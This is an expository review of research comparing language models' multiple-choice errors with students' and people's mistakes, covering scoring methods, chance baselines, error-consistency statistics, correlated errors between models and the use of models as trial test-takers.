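Even a Wrong Hit does not show why the model chose the answer. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) examines whether models favor answers that name well-known things, which is different from favoring answers that many people chose. Suppose a history question has a famous emperor as a distractor. Candidates might choose the emperor because they confused two dynasties, while a model might choose the same option because the name appears often in its training data. ANGO would still record a Wrong Hit.

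### What to report instead

The most useful addition to Human Hit would be Wrong Hits as a share of all hard items and as a share of the model's errors on those items. The first share shows how often a user would see a popular mistake on a hard question. The second shows how often the model's errors are popular mistakes, and is easier to compare between models of different accuracy. A separate figure should cover errors on easy items.

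Vision researchers already separate such figures. *HumanDec* (2026), which compares image-recognition models with people, reports accuracy alongside two measures of matching mistakes. The first is how often a model and a person choose the same wrong category when both are wrong. The second is how often the model's top choice matches the person's wrong answer, across all the images the person got wrong. A model that gets many of those images right will score low on the second measure, but not necessarily on the first.

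Researchers should report each figure with both a chance baseline, which is one in three for errors, and a human baseline, which is the share of people's own errors that fall on the most popular wrong answer. Based on ANGO's published totals, the human baseline could be anywhere between 33% and 100%, but anyone with the response distributions could calculate it exactly.

Results should also be broken down by how much people agreed, instead of splitting all items at 50%. In *TASTE*, a model trained to predict the designers' choices matched the majority on 61.1% of pairs overall. On pairs where the designers split three to two, it scored 60.2%, close to the 60% expected from a single designer. On unanimous pairs it scored 65.3%, while any designer on the panel would by definition score 100%. The model fell furthest short of the designers on the pairs they all agreed on, which the overall figure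 doesn't show.

A breakdown can also show whether disagreement among people explains a low score. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) asked ten people to sort images into one of two categories. When the ten split evenly, any answer a model gives agrees with exactly 50% of them. But the four models also averaged between 45.3% and 54.5% on images that people classified unanimously, where they could have scored 100%. Disagreement among people therefore did not explain why the models agreed with them no more than chance.

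Wrong Hits also need margins of error. If GPT-4 really had 173 Wrong Hits among 328 errors on hard items, the 95% margin of error on its 53% rate would be about 5.4 percentage points. This assumes that the items are independent, but ANGO includes questions about long passages, and a model that misreads a passage may miss several questions about it. Miller recommends treating such questions as a cluster. On one reading test, doing so roughly tripled the standard error.

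When two models have answered the same items, comparing them item by item is usually more precise than comparing their totals. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains why with the example of two exams, where a model that does better on last year's exam may have had easier questions. The paper also separates uncertainty about which questions are on the test from variation between a model's answers to the same question. Running each model several times reduces only the uncertainty from variation between answers.

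Most of this would take a benchmark's developer little extra work. Wang put ANGO's first test set on Hugging Face as a single file. A second file with each item's response distribution and each model's answer would let anyone calculate all of these figures or try a different rule for what counts as human.

### The case for the original score

Wang claimed only that Human Hit is a rough summary, and it has advantages in that role. For example, a researcher can calculate it without a full response distribution for each item.

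Combining right and wrong answers in one score is also useful because simulating an exam candidate requires a model that succeeds where people succeed and fails where they fail. A model that chose the most popular wrong answer on every item would get all 560 possible Wrong Hits, but it would also fail all 1,208 easy items, including those that almost everyone gets right. Counting only Wrong Hits would make this model look ideal, but its Human Hit of 31.7% would show that it imitates a candidate poorly.

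Human Hit is most informative when two models have nearly the same accuracy, because accuracy then cannot explain much of the difference between their scores. ChineseLLaMA-13B gave 490 correct answers and had 560 hits, while LLaMA2-7B gave 485 correct answers and had 528 hits. The difference in correct answers can explain only five of the 32 extra hits. The other 27 suggest that ChineseLLaMA-13B chose popular wrong answers more often relative to correct ones on hard items. If the two models' results were unrelated, the 95% margin on the difference in hits would be about 54, so the totals alone cannot rule out chance. An item-by-item comparison might rule it out if the two models tend to score hits on the same items.

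## Whether models choose the wrong answers students choose

The rates in the previous section are estimates because ANGO's published totals don't show how often a model's errors fall on the most popular wrong answer. Liu and colleagues counted these errors directly for Qwen and LLaMA models. They used 3,202 four-option items across six subjects, each answered by at least 50 students. Average human accuracy was 60.5%, almost the same as on ANGO.

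Unlike Human Hit, the study covers a model's errors on both easy and hard items. It tests whether models assign higher probabilities to the distractors that more students chose, and whether a model that gets an item wrong chooses the wrong answer most popular with students.

### Two ways to read a model's preference

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. Researchers can use these probabilities to see which option a model ranks highest, without having it write out an answer.

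One method compares the probabilities a model gives the letters A, B, C and D as the next token. Suppose it gives A 50%, B 30%, C 15% and D 5%. Its answer is A. If A is correct, the probabilities still show that B is the wrong answer the model is most likely to choose.

The other method uses the words of each option:

score(option) = (1/n) × Σ log P(tokenⱼ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the option, and P(tokenⱼ) is the probability of each token given everything before it. The option with the highest average is the model's choice.

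Averaging matters because every extra token lowers an option's total probability. Suppose one option is a single token with a probability of 0.15, and another has two tokens with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5. The longer option has a lower total probability (0.10) but a higher average log-probability (−1.15, compared with −1.90 for the shorter one).

### How often models and students agreed

The correlation between the probabilities models gave to wrong answers and the shares of students who chose those answers ranged from 0.28 to 0.37, depending on the model, when the probabilities were for the answers' letters. It ranged from 0.13 to 0.18 when they were for the answers' text. If the models' and students' preferences were unrelated, the correlation would be about zero.

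The second analysis looked only at items a model got wrong.

| | By letter | By text | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation over distractors | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.13 to 0.18 | 0 |
| Errors on the most popular wrong answer | 51.6% (Qwen-0.5B), 59.3% (Qwen-72B) | about 39% to 44% | 33.3% |

By letter, about 919 of Qwen-0.5B's 1,781 errors fell on the most popular wrong answer, compared with about 594 expected by chance. For Qwen-72B, 258 of 435 errors did, compared with 145 expected by chance. Both differences are far outside the margin of error. By text, the rates are also above the one in three expected by chance, but much closer to it.

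Popular mistakes make up a larger share of Qwen-72B's errors than of Qwen-0.5B's, but Qwen-72B makes far fewer of them. It chose the most popular wrong answer on 8% of all items, compared with 29% for Qwen-0.5B. Students chose that answer more often than Qwen-72B did, on at least 13% of items on average. They answered an average of 39.5% of items incorrectly, and the most popular of an item's three wrong answers must account for at least a third of the errors on that item.

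### The alignment score needs a baseline

Counting only exact matches treats the second most popular distractor like one that nobody chose. Liu and colleagues therefore also calculated an alignment score, which gives partial credit:

Alignment = (share of students who chose the model's distractor) / (share who chose the most popular wrong answer)

In one example, 30%, 20% and 15% of students choose the three wrong answers. A model scores 1 for choosing the first, 0.67 for the second and 0.50 for the third. Its overall score is the average over all the items it got wrong.

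Random errors on this item would average (1 + 0.67 + 0.50) / 3, or 0.72. The models' reported scores were 0.73 to 0.80 by letter and 0.65 to 0.69 by text. If 0.72 were the baseline for the whole test, some of the letter scores would be barely above chance and all the text scores would be below it.

But the baseline differs from item to item. For three distractors, it is:

Random alignment = (share of students who were wrong) / (3 × share who chose the most popular wrong answer)

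The next table compares the example with item 4 from the earlier ten-item test. Human accuracy is 35% on both. The last column gives the average score of real students who got the item wrong.

| Students choosing each distractor | Random errors | Student who was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, 20%, 15% | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 52%, 10%, 3% | 0.42 | 0.83 |

On the first item, a random guesser scores almost as well as a real student, so the score is little help in judging whether a model's errors resemble human ones. On the second, the student scores much higher than the guesser. An average alignment score of 0.75 could therefore be unimpressive on one set of items and strong on another.

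Liu and colleagues give no chance baseline, but their text results allow a rough estimate. Errors that matched the most popular wrong answer scored 1. If the lowest match rate, 39%, and the lowest alignment score, 0.65, belong to the same model, its other errors must have averaged about 0.43. If those errors were split evenly between the two less popular wrong answers, random errors on the same items would average (1 + 0.43 + 0.43) / 3, or 0.62. The same calculation with the highest values, 44% and 0.69, gives 0.63.

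The text scores are slightly better than the chance baseline of about 0.62, and the letter scores are clearly better, in line with the match rates. A proper baseline would use the exact items each model missed under each scoring method.

The same estimate gives a rough idea of how often students chose the most popular wrong answer. Random errors score 0.62 on an item where 54% of students' errors fall on one distractor. If that share is typical, the models' match rates by letter (51.6% and 59.3%) are about as high as a student's would be, and their rates by text are much lower. This comparison is rough because the 54% comes from items that models missed under text scoring.

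### Why letters and text give different results

Scoring by letter is closer to an exam, where students see all the options and pick one. Scoring by text measures the probability the model assigns to an answer's wording, which depends on more than whether the model treats the answer as correct.

A distractor with only one natural wording can beat a correct answer with many, because the model divides its probability among the different wordings. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC". If both are good answers but only "computer" is among the options, the probability the model gives to "PC" doesn't count toward "computer".

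The scoring method can greatly affect accuracy. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on eight benchmarks in *Models Know Models Best*. On MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, average accuracy was 63.6% by letter and 40.1% by text. The text prompts left out the list of options, which is a serious handicap on a question such as "Which of the following is a renewable energy source?" But on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, accuracy was 70.8% by text and 34.4% by letter.

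These results matter when comparing models' mistakes with students' because the two methods produce different errors from the same model. If a model picks the correct letter but gives a higher text score to a distractor, text scoring records an error that may come from the distractor's wording. There is little reason to expect such errors to match students' misconceptions. Many of them would pull the match rate towards one in three, even if the model's other errors closely matched students' errors.

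Letter scoring can create its own errors, since a model may favour a particular letter or position. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, found extreme cases on a set of 250 yes-or-no logic puzzles. One model was right on all 122 items where the answer was "Yes" and wrong on all 128 where it was "No", and another did the reverse. Such a bias would be harder to notice on a four-option test, but a model that favours C will still often choose whichever distractor is there.

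Luo and colleagues also separated the effect of showing letters from the effect of scoring them. They gave 18 models 2,399 items in three ways: unlabelled options scored by text, labelled options scored by text, and labelled options scored by letter, with identical prompts for the last two. They then measured how far models tended to succeed or fail together on items with the same correct letter or position. Showing the labels made little difference to this tendency, but scoring by letter instead of text strengthened it, so a model's success depended more on where the correct answer was.

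Even so, letters did not determine most choices. When the researchers reassigned the letters but left the options in place, models chose the same option 57% of the time and the same letter only 19% of the time. Because the options did not move, the 57% may partly reflect a preference for position.

The better method depends on the size of the model. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) looked for the methods that best tracked progress during training. For models with 2 billion parameters, they preferred scoring the text of answers without showing the alternatives. Choosing among lettered options became more competitive as models got larger, probably because a model has to connect each answer with its label. A single method used on models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters may therefore measure some of them better than others.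 Qwen-0.5B chose the right letter on 44% of Liu and colleagues' items, so it could use the letters at least some of the time.

Both scoring methods skip any reasoning the model would write before answering, and that reasoning could correct a mistake or introduce a new one. Researchers who want to know which mistakes users will encounter can instead let the model write its answer.

### Does a larger model make more human mistakes?

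When the models answered by letter, the share of their errors that matched students' most popular wrong answer rose from 51.6% in the smallest Qwen model to 59.3% in the largest. The 95% margin of error on this difference is about five percentage points, so sampling noise alone probably doesn't explain it. But the two models missed different items, which could account for the whole increase.

Suppose a test has 200 items. On 100 of them, one distractor attracts 70% of any model's errors. On the other 100, models that err choose each of the three distractors equally often. A small model misses 50 items of each kind, so about 52% of its errors fall on the most popular wrong answer. A large model misses 20 of the first kind and eight of the second, so its share is about 60%. The large model's errors look more human, even though both models are equally likely to choose the most popular wrong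 answer when they miss an item of a given kind.

Mistakes in the answer key could have a similar effect, because the best students and the best models may both choose the answer that is actually correct. Suppose that 1% of the 3,202 items, or 32, were marked with the wrong answer and that Qwen-72B chose the most popular "wrong" answer on all of them. Without these items, its match rate would fall from 59.3% to about 56%. The effect on Qwen-0.5B would be smaller, because it makes many more real errors.

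The correlation analysis avoids part of this problem because a model can rank the distractors on an item it gets right. But a correlation over three distractors is very unstable. If there are no ties, a rank correlation, which uses only their order, can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Swapping the two least popular distractors lowers it from 1 to 0.5, even if only one more student chose one than the other.

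Averaging over thousands of items removes most of this noise. If the model's preferences were unrelated to the students', the average over 3,202 independent items would almost always be within 0.025 of zero, so even the lowest text result, 0.13, is unlikely to be due to chance. But the average doesn't show how the agreement is spread across items. An average of 0.30 could mean that the model agrees slightly with students on most items, or that it agrees perfectly on 30% of them and not at all on the rest.

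The student data are noisy too. Suppose 30% of all students would choose one distractor and 20% another. In a sample of 50 students, more would choose the second than the first about 13% of the time. A model that always chose the most popular distractor among all students would therefore appear to miss it on some items. Fifty was the minimum number of students per item, so this would happen less often on items with more students.

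### What Liu and colleagues concluded

Liu and colleagues describe the correlations as moderate and conclude that when models err, they tend to choose the answers that commonly mislead students. They found this in both small and large models. The match rates by letter support this conclusion well, but the match rates by text support only a weaker version.

They also conclude that a gap remains between the models' underlying reasoning and the way people think about confusing distractors. Their data are consistent with this but do not test it directly, since the data consist of probabilities and choices. The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured, since the correlations by text were about half as large as those by letter.

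The study suggests using small models to generate distractors, because they seem to find the same options confusing as large models do and cost less to run. A small model's preferences do give test designers some information about which of several existing distractors will attract the most students. But the models in the study chose among distractors that someone had already written. A model could do that reasonably well and still write new distractors that no students choose.

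### Results from newer models

Liu and colleagues published their results in February 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. The closest replication, *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested 42 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5.5, on English reading comprehension items from Cambridge exams. The models reasoned step by step before giving a letter, so the study compares written answers rather than probabilities.

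Each model took the test four times, once with no role and once each in the role of a weak, average and good test-taker. The roles barely affected accuracy, which was on average 0.56 percentage points higher in the "good" role than in the "weak" one. Chen and colleagues pooled all 168 sets of answers and compared them with human choices on 502 items.

The most popular distractor in the pool was also the most popular among people on 53.9% of items (95% confidence interval 49.2% to 59.0%). The chance rate was 34.9%, slightly above one in three because two or more distractors tied for first place among people on 24 items, and choosing any of them counted as a match.

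The average rank correlation within items was 0.27, close to the lower end of Liu and colleagues' results by letter. Identifying the top distractor could account for most of this correlation. If the pool ranked that distractor first on 53.9% of items and otherwise ordered the distractors at random, the average correlation would be about 0.23. The pool's rankings may therefore contain little information about whether people preferred the second distractor to the third.

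Chen and colleagues' 53.9% measures something different from Liu and colleagues' similar figures of 51.6% and 59.3%. It is the share of items on which the wrong answer chosen most often by many models, taken together, is also the one people choose most often, whereas Liu and colleagues report the share of one model's errors that match the most popular wrong answer. Pooling smooths out the oddities of individual models, so a single model might match people on fewer items.

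Pooling also gives weak models more influence, because they make more errors. Llama 2-7B was right about 41% of the time, so it missed roughly 465 of the full set of 793 items per run. GPT-5.5 was right 96% of the time and missed about 30. The result therefore mainly reflects the errors of weaker models and cannot show whether GPT-5.5's few mistakes are the ones students make.

A test of stronger models had similar results. *Reasoning‐optimised large language models reach near‐expert accuracy on board‐style orthopaedic exams* compared seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with the users of an exam-preparation website on 702 questions. Of the models' wrong answers, 61% were the wrong option that users chose most often, 19% were options of middling popularity, and 20% were options that users rarely chose. Random errors would match the most popular wrong option 33%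 of the time on a four-option question and 25% of the time on a five-option one.

Few users make the mistakes in the 20%, which suggests that many of the models' errors would be familiar to a teacher but a sizeable minority would not. The proportions may vary from one model to another, although the differences between models were close to, but did not reach, statistical significance (p = 0.067).

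However, the models and the users often got different questions wrong. The correlation between a model's results and the share of users who answered each question correctly was only 0.24 to 0.33. It was lowest for o3, the most accurate model, whose advantage seemed to come mostly from the questions users found hardest.

Matches are less common in simulated classrooms. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models play students of different abilities on American school mathematics tests. The most popular wrong answer in the simulated class matched that of real students on about 31% to 47% of items, depending on the model. Four-option items have three wrong answers, so the chance rate is one in three rather than the 25% given in the paper, and the lowest results are no better than chance.

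Even when a pool of models identifies popular distractors, it may not reveal which students they attract. Some distractors attract mainly weak students, while others also attract fairly strong ones. Chen and colleagues measured how choosing each distractor related to overall ability, first among people and then among the models. The two sets of results had a correlation of only 0.09, compared with 0.32 for how often people and models chose each distractor.

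## Agreement beyond chance, and errors that models share with each other

Before comparing which wrong options a model and a person choose, researchers can check whether the two get the same items wrong. Counting how often they agree is not enough, because two accurate answerers often agree by chance, as in the earlier example with 70% accuracy.

Error consistency corrects for this. It uses Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic from 1960 for comparing how two people classify the same cases:

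Expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies of the two answerers, who agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. Kappa is 1 if they miss exactly the same items, about zero if their errors are unrelated, and negative if they agree less often than they would with unrelated errors.

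Suppose a person is right on 60% of items, a model is right on 58%, and they agree (both right or both wrong) on 60%. The agreement expected by chance is 0.60 × 0.58 + 0.40 × 0.42, or 51.6%. Kappa is therefore (0.600 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516), or about 0.17. The table shows where the extra agreement comes from.

| | If errors are unrelated | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 34.8% | 39% |
| Both wrong | 16.8% | 21% |
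| Only the person right | 25.2% | 21% |
| Only the model right | 23.2% | 19% |

Klein and colleagues offer a more intuitive way to read kappa. They consider a model that copies the person's result, right or wrong, on some share of the items and answers the rest independently. If the two have the same accuracy, kappa equals that share. In this example their accuracies are almost the same, so the agreement is what we would see if the model copied about 17% of the person's results.

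A kappa of 0.17 could also be due to chance if the test is small. If the errors were unrelated, kappa would fall within about 0.20 of zero 95% of the time on a test of 100 items, and within about 0.06 on a test of 1,000. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per answerer.

### From image recognition to language models

Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann introduced error consistency in 2020, in *Beyond Accuracy*. Some of the images they showed to people and image-recognition networks combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Kappa on these images was 0.33 between people but 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. It was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system, so the two networks missed many of the same images despite their different designs.

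Klein and colleagues later calculated confidence intervals for a larger study with 52 networks. The main finding, that people were more consistent with each other than with the networks, held up. But every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so the data could not show which of two similarly ranked networks was more human-like.

Researchers have since used kappa with language models. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), people and models answered 500 questions by searching a collection of 800 PDF documents with the same search tool. People and Google's Gemini 3 Pro were both right about 82% of the time, but kappa between them was only 0.24, compared with about 0.43 for pairs of models with similar accuracy. People missed 86 questions, and Gemini missed 33 of those. If their errors were unrelated, Gemini would have missed about 15 of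 them.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 20 models that answer questions about images, using 960 questions with two options each. The highest kappas between a model and the majority answer of a group of people were about 0.4. Kappa between one person and the majority of the others was 0.63 when people read the question first and could look at the image for as long as they liked.

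### Unequal accuracy and shared difficulty

A large difference in accuracy can by itself make kappa low. Suppose a person is right on 60% of items and a model on 96%. Even if the model misses only items that the person also misses, they agree on 64%. Chance agreement would be 59.2%, so kappa is at most 0.12. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes part of the low error consistency between people and vision models to such differences in accuracy.

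A positive kappa may also mean only that both answerers find the same items hard, because the formula treats every item as equally hard. Suppose two answerers are each right on 80% of the easier half of a test and 40% of the harder half, and their errors are independent within each half. They will agree on 68% of the easier items and 52% of the harder ones, or 60% overall. Each is right 60% of the time overall, so expected agreement is 52% and kappa is 0.17, the same as in the first example.

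Kang and colleagues used a stricter baseline to deal with this. They shuffled each model's correct answers among items that people found about equally hard, which preserved the model's accuracy and its advantage on easier items. They wanted to know whether the models' errors were more like those of people who saw an image for 80 milliseconds or those of people who could look longer after reading the question.

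Of the 14 models that process the image and question together, nine made errors like those of the people who could look longer, and the resemblance was stronger than the baseline predicted. Most of the six models that process the image and question separately had errors closest to those of the people who only glimpsed the image, but the models' accuracy and the difficulty of the items were enough to explain this.

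### The wrong option matters too

Models X and Y in the earlier ten-item example missed the same three items, so the kappa between them is 1, even though they never chose the same wrong option. Kappa depends only on whether each answer was right. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) pointed out this limitation soon after researchers began using kappa to compare people with networks.

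Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, changed the measure so that two answerers agree only if they choose the same option. For the person and model with accuracies of 60% and 58%, expected agreement on four-option items then falls from 51.6% to 40.4%:

0.60 × 0.58 + (0.40 × 0.42) / 3 = 0.404

The formula divides by three because two answerers who each pick one of the three distractors at random will pick the same one a third of the time. The full version also uses the probabilities a model gives to each option, because two models that split 51–49 and 49–51 between two options have different top choices but almost the same probabilities.

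Goel and colleagues applied their measure to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They compared each model with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that the more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were.

This measure still mixes agreement on right answers with agreement on wrong ones. To look at mistakes alone, researchers can use the same-wrong-answer rate:

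Same-wrong-answer rate = (items where both choose the same wrong option) / (items both miss)

If errors are random, two models that both miss a four-option item should choose the same wrong answer one time in three. A shared tendency to choose a particular letter can raise that rate. Suppose two models both miss twelve items where the correct answer is D, and each answers C eight times, A twice and B twice. Even if each model's answers are spread over the items independently of the other's, they will match on six of the twelve on average, because both choose C most often.

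A permutation test accounts for such habits. Researchers take the items both models missed, keep one model's wrong answers in place and shuffle the other's among the items. They repeat the shuffle thousands of times, counting the matches each time. The average number of matches is the baseline, and the p-value is the share of shuffles with at least as many matches as the real data.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that models' preferences for certain answer letters can create patterns that look like shared gaps in knowledge. Among 24 models, a letter preference was the strongest pattern beyond overall ability. This pattern stayed with the letters when Ali rotated the answer options. Most of it came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so one model with a strong letter preference can distort an analysis of many.

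### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) report the largest study of how often models give the same wrong answer. They used the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, Stanford University's leaderboard. For every pair of models, they calculated how often the two chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

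| | Models | Questions | Average same-wrong-answer rate | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

The random rate is lower on the Hugging Face leaderboard because most of its questions have ten options. Every pair of models there agreed more often than the random rate, and 97.5% of pairs on Helm did too.

Some of this agreement arises because the models are related. Two Llama models, one of which Meta built from the other, matched on 97% of their shared errors on Helm. A Google model and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87%, although neither company had publicly said that the models were connected. Agreement within such pairs is not independent evidence that an option is tempting.

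Sharing a company or architecture does not fully explain why models share errors. Kim and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects of company and accuracy, and also of architecture in the Hugging Face data, and found that more accurate models still shared more errors. On Helm, the regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies share errors at a rate of about 60%, rising to about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Errors in the answer key could contribute to this pattern, as they could to the matches between models and students.

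Shared errors can distort scores when one model grades another. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the rest. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

Shared errors can also limit the benefit of a vote among several models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. A vote that includes weaker models could score below the best model even without shared errors, but the 87% figure suggests that many wrong answers reinforced each other instead of cancelling out.

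In a smaller study, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) used the permutation test to compare OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models from Anthropic. The study used 46 items from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. Students in a graduate computer science course had run GPT-4.1 repeatedly for an assignment. Ding ran the Claude models repeatedly on the same items and compared each model's most common answer to each item.

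| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Items both missed | Same wrong option | Expected from shuffling | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% | 0.07 |

Letter habits are unlikely to explain the matches for Haiku and Sonnet, but the result for Opus is not statistically significant. The baselines may be slightly too low, because a simple shuffle can move a wrong letter to an item where that letter is correct, so no match is possible. Even with a baseline of one in three, random errors would produce ten or more matches out of 15 less than 1% of the time.

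Faulty items may be a bigger problem. All four models missed the same six of the 46 items, including one where the official answer was B and every model chose D. Ding notes that some GPQA items seem ambiguous or have the wrong official answer. If all six were faulty and GPT-4.1 and Haiku matched on each, only four matches on nine items would remain.

### Comparing people with models, and models with models

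Shuffling preserves how often each model picks each letter but doesn't account for how tempting each wrong option is. On item 4 of the ten-item example, 80% of the people who answered wrongly chose B. Two people drawn at random from everyone who missed that item would give the same answer about 67% of the time, even if nothing else connected them.

If a model and people choose the same wrong answer, and most other models choose it too, the match may reflect that answer's appeal to anyone who doesn't know the correct one. That appeal might come from a widespread misconception, which models could learn from human writing, but it might also come from the wording of the option.

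*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures agreement between pairs of models on GPQA Diamond against a separate baseline for each question, calculated without the pair being compared. Two models count as agreeing beyond chance only if they match more often than the question's distractors would lead us to expect.

As a similar control, a study of human misconceptions should compare human–model agreement with model–model agreement on the same items. Suppose a model and a person choose the same wrong option on 55% of the items they both miss. If two models from different companies also match on 55%, the human–model figure is not evidence that the model especially resembles people. If the two models match on 80%, they share mistakes with each other that they do not share with people. The evidence for human-like errors would be stronger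 if one model matched people on 55% of these items while other models matched people on only 40%.

Models and people have to be compared on the same items because some tests have much more tempting distractors than others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions. It contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research, so some of the difference could be due to the questions.

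Two of the studies that used kappa include this control. Models agreed more with each other than with people, both on images that mixed shapes and textures (0.71 versus 0.07) and in the document search (about 0.43 versus 0.24). But these studies measured whether people and models miss the same items, not whether they choose the same wrong options.

For wrong options, a response distribution is enough to calculate the human side of the comparison. Let qᵢ be the share of people choosing distractor i among those who got the item wrong. Then:

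Human–human match = Σ qᵢ²

Human–model match = qᵢ for the distractor the model chose

Averaged over the three items that Model X missed, two people who were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 59% of the time, and Model X matched a person who was wrong 71% of the time. Model X's rate is higher because it always chooses the most popular wrong answer, while individual people vary. Researchers could calculate both figures with Liu and colleagues' student data, then check how often the Qwen and LLaMA models chose the same wrong answers as each other.

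## Using models to stand in for students or predict their mistakes

Before using an exam, test designers usually try out the questions on hundreds or thousands of people. If models made the same mistakes as students, they could replace some of those people. Most comparisons so far have looked at the mistakes models make when asked for the right answer. Test designers can also ask a model to predict which mistake students will make, or to imitate a student with a particular misconception. A model can be good at one of these and bad at the others.

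### One fraction item, three abilities

Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026), who created the *FoundationalASSIST* dataset, give the example of an item that asks for 1/2 + 1/3, which is 5/6. The distractor 2/5 comes from the widespread misconception that you add the numerators and the denominators separately, but another distractor, 1/5, is harder to explain.

| Ability | Request to the model | Answer that shows the ability |
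|---|---|---|
| Making the mistake | Solve 1/2 + 1/3. | 2/5 |
| Predicting the mistake | The correct answer is 5/6. Which wrong answer do students choose most often? | 2/5 |
| Imitating the misconception | Answer as a student who adds numerators and denominators separately. | 2/5, and 2/7 for 1/3 + 1/4 |

A strong model will solve the item correctly but may still predict that students will answer 2/5, perhaps because its training data included teaching materials that discuss this error. A weak model may answer 2/5 itself but predict that students will choose 1/5. To imitate a student, a model must follow the stated rule, which it could do without information about how common the rule is. It must also apply the rule only to the right problems, because a student who adds fractions this way may still multiply them correctly.

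People can also know the right answer without knowing the popular wrong one. *Understanding Misconceptions* (Sadler and Sonnert) describes a study in which 181 American middle-school science teachers answered test items and predicted which wrong answer their students would choose most often. Twelve items had one distractor that drew at least half of students' wrong answers. On these items, 41.8% of the teachers' responses gave the right answer but missed the popular wrong one, and only 2.0% identified the popular wrong answer but missed the right one. Most teachers who got an item wrong had chosen the popular misconception themselves, and someone who believes an answer is correct will not name it as a mistake. The prediction task in *FoundationalASSIST* removes this obstacle by telling the model the correct answer.

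### Models as trial test-takers

Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, tested whether 18 models could replace people in exam trials. The models had between half a billion and 72 billion parameters, and all had received instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests. The researchers used two public datasets with human results: 549 reading, history and economics items from NAEP, the American national school assessment, and 504 reading items from Cambridge exams for learners of English.

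The prompt asked for only the letter of the correct answer. Säuberli and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the four letters over four orderings, so that each option appeared once in every position. They treated the result as the response distribution of a group of people, so a 30% probability for B meant that 30% of the group chose B.

Most models, especially the large ones, put nearly all their probability on one option, while people's answers varied much more. The researchers corrected for this with temperature scaling, which spreads the probabilities out:

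new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature T of 2 changes probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1% to about 65%, 17%, 12% and 7%. Scaling keeps the options in the same order, so a model's least likely distractor stays the least likely. Säuberli and colleagues chose the temperature that best fit the human answers for each model and group of items, then compared the model with those same answers. This makes their results a best case, because someone trying out a new exam would have no human answers to fit.

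"Psychometric plausibility" is the researchers' term for how human a model's responses look under the standard methods of test analysis. They measured it in three ways. To compare whole response distributions, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in its usual form is:

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of people choosing option i, and qᵢ is the model's probability for it. D is zero if the distributions are identical. On item 4 of the earlier ten-item example, 35% of people chose the correct answer, and 52%, 10% and 3% chose the distractors. A model that assigns 55% to the correct answer and 15% to each distractor has a D of 0.40. If it assigns 30%, 10% and 5% to the distractors instead, D falls to 0.11.

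After calibration, larger models matched people's answers more closely than smaller ones did. But Säuberli and colleagues also built a simple baseline that gave the correct answer the same probability on every item and split the rest equally among the distractors. Only a few very large models clearly beat it, and only on the Cambridge items for the lowest of four proficiency levels. The researchers conclude that models are bad at predicting which distractors will attract people. In one example, many students asked to pick the most common measure of inflation chose gross domestic product instead of the consumer price index, but Qwen2.5-0.5B gave gross domestic product almost no probability.

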